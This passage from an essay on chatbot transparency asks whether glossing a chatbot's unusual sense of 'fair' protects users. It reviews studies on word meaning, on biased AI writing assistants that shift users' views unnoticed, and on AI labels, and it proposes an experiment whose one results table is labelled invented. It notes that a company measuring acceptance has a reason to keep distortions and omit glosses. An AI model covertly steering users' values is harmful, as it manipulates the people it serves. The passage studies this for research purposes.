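Researchers could run such a test with bonuses. One group would ask a chatbot about ten bonuses and receive splits by replacement cost, which it would call fair without comment. Another group would receive splits by hours. The researchers would then ask everyone to divide $4,000 fairly, without the chatbot, between two people who had each worked 40 hours, one of whom would cost three times as much to replace as the other. A split by hours would give each person $2,000, while a split by replacement cost would give them $3,000 and $1,000. Afterwards, the researchers would ask whether participants had noticed anything odd about how the chatbot used "fair".

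The researchers would also have to decide whether to show the replacement costs during the ten questions. Participants who never saw the costs could hardly learn the sense, because they would have nothing to connect the sums to. At most they might pick up a vague idea that somebody usually deserves more. Participants who saw the costs could learn the sense, much as Markham and colleagues' participants could see which relative the alien meant, but they would also have enough information to notice it. People who took up the sense without noticing, as the critics fear, would therefore be those who saw the costs, moved towards $3,000 and reported nothing unusual.

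Even that result would have two explanations. Some participants might have come to mean something new by "fair", while others might mean what they always meant but have decided, after seeing ten examples, that people who are hard to replace deserve more. To tell these apart, the researchers could ask participants about a manager who splits a bonus by hours and calls it fair. Someone who has changed her mind about pay should say that he is wrong. Someone who has only learned a new use of the word might say that he is right in his own sense. But if she has forgotten that she ever used the word differently, she will also say that he is wrong.

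## Whether marking changes what hearers do

Telling the manager what her chatbot means by "fair" protects her only if it changes what she does next. For example, she might refuse the split, ask for another one, or keep the figures without taking the word as praise. Nobody seems to have tested this with a value word like "fair". The nearest evidence is about planets, dinosaurs and zombies, and about how people respond when researchers warn them that an AI is biased.

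### Teaching people what experts mean

In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tried to change what "planet" and "dinosaur" meant to adults who already used both words. Astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, and palaeontologists now count birds as dinosaurs, so dinosaurs are not extinct. When the study ran in December 2022, Landes and Reuter estimated that 60% to 80% of the people they could recruit online still had the older idea of a planet, and 70% to 100% had the older idea of a dinosaur.

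The experiment had 1,091 participants, mostly in Britain. Of these, 730 read an explanation of how experts use the word "planet" or "bird". Some read a text of about 200 words that quoted NASA and the BBC on planets or *Scientific American* on birds. Others read a longer version with pictures, for example of Pluto's orbit or of emus. The control group of 361 people read no explanation.

Landes and Reuter then disguised the test as an unrelated survey, which the readers could take between two hours and three days later. It came from a different account, looked different, and mixed one question about Pluto or dinosaurs with four about other things. Half of those who took it did so within about five hours. Of the 560 readers who came back, the researchers dropped 12 who had guessed the purpose, leaving 548.

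Each person took one of three tests. Some completed the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...", and some listed three characteristics that came to mind. Others saw four examples, one of them Pluto or a seagull, and picked out the planets or the dinosaurs. The researchers counted answers that contradicted expert usage, such as "planet" or "extinct", and compared the readers with the control group.

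| Test | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting examples | χ² = 33.48, p < 0.001 | χ² = 36.61, p < 0.001 |
| Completing a sentence | χ² = 8.67, p = 0.003 | χ² = 2.88, p = 0.089 |
| Listing characteristics | χ² = 8.05, p = 0.005 | χ² = 0.77, p = 0.38 |

Here χ² (chi-squared) grows with the difference between the two groups' answers, and p is the probability of a difference this large if the reading had no effect. Reading changed people's answers about "planet" on all three tests. On the two open-ended tests, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was about 20 percentage points lower among readers than in the control group. Answers about "dinosaur" changed only when people sorted examples. The short text about planets had a reliable effect only on sorting, while the illustrated one had an effect on every test, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between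 them.

People learned to count a seagull as a dinosaur but still wrote "extinct" when they saw the word "dinosaur". Landes and Reuter acknowledge that sorting may test only what people know about science, or that readers may have ended up with two senses of the word, as with "fruit" in the kitchen and in botany. Similarly, a manager who has read the chatbot's gloss could say which splits the chatbot calls fair and still think of hours when anyone else uses the word. This would please people who want her to keep control of her own concepts, but it would disappoint anyone who hopes to reform "fair" with a one-sentence explanation.

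The dinosaur texts may have had an effect that the study did not detect. Each comparison involved about 90 readers and 60 people who had read nothing, and a study of that size would usually miss a real change of ten percentage points.

In a follow-up with 180 people, 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Many readers may therefore have already partly accepted the new sense of "planet". People also rated Pluto as more typical of planets than eagles are of dinosaurs (0.45 against −1.17 on a scale from −3 to 3). Landes and Reuter also suspect that narrowing a word is easier than broadening it, but the follow-up was inconclusive on this. Most managers have never heard of a fair split based on replacement cost, so a gloss on "fair" probably resembles the dinosaur texts more than the planet ones.

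Every text in the study explained the new usage openly, so the study can't show whether explaining a new sense works better than silently using it. Every text also credited the usage to experts, so the study can't show whether readers followed the reasons or the authority of NASA. Neither word was evaluative, and Landes and Reuter say they have yet to test evaluative words. They chose words on which experts agree because they thought it unethical to use their own authority to spread concepts that don't serve participants' interests as thinkers. A test of a new sense of "fair" couldn't meet that condition, because experts don't agree on what the word should mean.

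### Old associations that survive an explanation

In *Conceptual control* (2025), the philosopher Eugen Fischer gives a theory of why an explanation changes some responses more than others. He starts from the finding that a word brings typical features to mind almost at once, whatever the context, so that "tomato" makes people think of red within a quarter of a second. When a word has several related senses, readers often begin with the associations of the most common one and discard those that don't fit. To understand "Jack sees the risk", they keep the idea that Jack knows about something and discard the idea that it is in front of his eyes.

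On this theory, readers can't fully discard the unwanted part of a word's usual sense if that sense is much more common than the others, the new sense is formed by removing part of it, and they still need some of the features that usually occur together in it. The features they still need keep reactivating the ones they are trying to drop. Adding "in a special sense" would help if the special sense had its own associations to strengthen, as "mint" does when it means a place that makes coins, but not if readers have to suppress half of a single set of associations.

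In *Lingering stereotypes* (2019), Fischer and Engelhardt played 38 students sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". They measured the students' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and then asked how plausible each sentence was. Jack's sentence is more plausible when "sees" is taken figuratively, because people know their past problems better than their future ones. But the students rated sentences like Jack's as less plausible, and their pupils widened after hearing them. When "is aware of" replaced "sees", the students rated both kinds of sentence equally plausible.

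The students had apparently inferred that Jack's problems were in front of him. Yet 23 students from the same university had been very confident that such inferences are wrong. They rated whether issues that somebody sees are in front of him at an average of 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.7 for a car that somebody sees. The pupil measurements are weaker evidence than the ratings because they didn't differ reliably between "sees" and "is aware of".

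In those sentences the clue to the special sense came after the verb, so an earlier clue might work better. Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) put the clue first in *Reasoning with Polysemes*. Participants read that some vessels were far out at sea and looked small to Eve, and then either that she thought they were small or that she thought they were big. Distant ships look small even to people who know they are big, so there is no reason to think Eve was fooled. In two of the three experiments, participants on average still found it more plausible that she thought the vessels were small.

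In the second experiment, only 4 of 45 students rated the "big" endings at least as plausible as the "small" ones. When the researchers mixed in sentences that were hard to judge, 26 of 48 people did so in the laboratory and 64 of 175 online. Fischer and colleagues think the hard sentences made people reflect, though they proposed this after seeing the data and say it needs a proper test. If they are right, a contrast may protect the manager better than a gloss, because three splits side by side give her something to work out.

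The closest test of an explained sense uses the word "zombie". In his argument against materialism, the philosopher David Chalmers uses it for an imaginary being that has a body like ours and behaves like us but has no conscious experience. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, asked people to imagine that scientists copy a person molecule by molecule. The copy has the same body and brain and behaves in the same way, but "all is dark inside". One group read a text that called the copy a "zombie", with scare quotes at first mention, and the other read one that called it a "duplicate".

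The analysis included 247 people who had read attentively enough. The zombie group was slightly more likely to say the copy had features of film zombies, such as a rotting body, even though the text had ruled these out. Among the 188 people who fully accepted that the copy had the same brain and behaviour, 32% of the zombie group denied that it could have conscious experiences, against 20% of the duplicate group. The figures for denying it an inner life with feelings and emotions were 40% and 20%.

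Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, is sceptical because philosophers made the same argument for years with labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man", and those versions did not seem notably less effective. This is a reasonable point about the argument's success among philosophers, but it doesn't explain why the two groups answered differently.

A more serious limit for the question of marking is that both groups read the same description. Their answers show how much of the old sense remained, but not how much the description removed. To measure that, Fischer and Sytsma would have needed a group that read about a "zombie" without any explanation. The experiments on "see" and "look" didn't compare marked and unmarked uses of the same word either. The claim that marking can't stop these inferences is a plausible prediction from Fischer's theory of reading,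 but nobody has tested it directly.

### What might remain in a marked "fair"

If the theory extends to value words, the manager could read and understand "By 'fair' I mean in proportion to replacement cost" and still feel that the second worker has nothing to complain about. She would keep the idea that a fair division follows some principle, but fail to discard the idea that nobody can reasonably resent it. In Simon and Jerit's experiment, readers supported a ban less if the article they read used only "fetus" than if it used "baby", the more emotional word, but the experiment didn't test whether defining a word could weaken its emotional effect.

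The effect may not extend to "fair." The experiments cover verbs of seeing and appearing and one noun from horror films. Fischer reports that researchers have found the effect only for words whose most common sense accounts for at least two-thirds of their uses. "Fair" may have no such sense, since people use it for dividing things equally, by hours worked, and in other ways. But nearly all of those uses express approval, which is what a gloss would have to remove.

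Old associations can also lose their influence. In an early experiment that Fischer describes, "homophobic" still suggested a mental health condition, as "claustrophobic" does, but the suggestion didn't affect people's later judgments. He connects this with activism that made the newer use of "-phobic" more common. A chatbot company could hope for the same with "fair", but a manager who has read one gloss has not had that much exposure to the new use.

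Fischer advises anyone who gives an old word a new sense to choose a word whose main sense needs something added rather than cancelled. By this rule, "fair" is a poor choice for replacement cost, because the new sense cancels both of the manager's usual ways of dividing the money.

### Warning people about a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers instructed it to argue in favour of social media for some writers and against it for others. They also inserted a hidden reminder of this instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to follow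 the writer's own opinion. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's side.

In the earlier study, nobody warned the writers that the assistant was biased. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards those of a biased assistant. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This time the researchers told some participants, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, but Mor Naaman, one of the team, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Participants also tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed.

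This may be less discouraging for marking than it looks, because a gloss explains how a word is being used and a general warning does not. A writer who knows only that an assistant is biased must find the bias in suggestions that read like ordinary sentences. The manager who knows that the assistant is using "fair" to mean replacement cost can ask for a split by hours instead.

More specific knowledge of AI's effects hasn't deterred people either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were AI-assisted. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but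 still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them.

Similarly, a manager could know that the chatbot uses "fair" in an odd sense and still keep the reply because it sounds confident. When Röttger and colleagues trained models to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, writers accepted the models' text less often. A company that judges its chatbot by how often users accept its answers would therefore have a reason to keep the distortions and perhaps to omit glosses.

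### Labels that name the author

A common proposal for AI transparency is to label AI-written text. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

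*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a representative sample of British adults. An AI label made people see an article about a policy proposal as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy, but didn't significantly change their support for it. Whether the article argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference.

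These labels disclose where a text came from, not the sense of any word in it. The manager already knows that she is talking to a chatbot, and "AI-generated" printed above $6,000, $2,000 and $1,000 would not lead her to think of replacement cost. At most it might make her trust all three figures a little less, including the third worker's $1,000, which matches the split by hours exactly. So the failure of labels to reduce persuasion is little reason to expect glosses to fail, but it is a good reason to deny that a company has marked its use of "fair" by printing a notice that its chatbot is an AI and may be wrong.

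### A chatbot tested in four conditions

Researchers could test marking directly by adding a gloss group and a contrast group to the experiment with ten bonuses. The usual-sense group would again get splits by hours, and the unflagged group would get splits by replacement cost. The gloss group would get the same sums as the unflagged group and also read what "fair" means. The chatbot would show the contrast group an equal split, a split by hours and a split by replacement cost, and label each one. All participants would see the workers' hours and replacement costs and decide on the final division.

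A few days later, the same people would receive a survey disguised as unrelated, as in Landes and Reuter's study. It would describe a firm that divides a bonus by replacement cost, which gives one worker $1,000 less than he would get if the bonus were divided by hours or equally, and ask whether he has a reason to complain. The question avoids the word "fair" because the researchers want to know whether the approval the word expresses has carried over to dividing bonuses this way. It also matters that the chatbot is absent from the survey. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) uses a similar sequence, in which people first read news statements with cues about biased wording and later look for biased words without the cues. The researchers would wait until the end to ask whether participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot.

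The table gives invented results: the number of people out of 100 who say that the worker has no reason to complain.

| Usual sense | Unflagged | Gloss | Contrast | View that the result would favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Unflagged use is ordinary speech |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 | Unflagged use misleads, and marking cures it |
| 30 | 60 | 55 | 30 | A gloss is not enough, but a contrast is |
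| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Marking is not enough |

If all four groups gave the same answers, defenders of unflagged use would have their best evidence yet, especially if most of the unflagged group had noticed the odd sense and ignored it. The evidence would be weaker if nobody had noticed, because participants may have paid out the wrong sums during the ten questions without changing their minds. The researchers should therefore also record which sums participants chose.

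The result in the second row would support both the critics of unflagged revision and those who think marking makes revision legitimate, since their claims are compatible. It would not count against Queloz and Bieber, who ask who is entitled to change a shared word, or Marques, who asks whether the new sense is a good one. Fischer's theory and his colleagues' guess about reflection suggest a result roughly like the third row. Someone who accepted that result could still hold that marking makes a new sense legitimate, but only if the marking went beyond a gloss.

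A gloss with a small effect would be hard to distinguish from one with no effect. About 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 per group. If 77% of participants returned for the second survey, as they did for Landes and Reuter, the researchers would need to recruit about 2,000 per group to keep 1,500. They would also have to explain the deception to the unflagged group afterwards, and Naaman's experience suggests that the explanation might not undo the effect.

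The result in the last row might have arisen because participants responded only to the approving word, or because seeing ten splits convinced them that people who are hard to replace deserve more. A fifth group could separate these explanations, as "duplicate" did for Fischer and Sytsma. It would receive the same sums under the name "replacement-weighted split", and the chatbot would never call them fair. If 60 of every 100 people in that group also saw no reason for the worker to complain, the sums or the idea behind them would have persuaded people without the word "fair". If only 30 did, the word would have influenced people in the original group despite both the gloss and the contrast.
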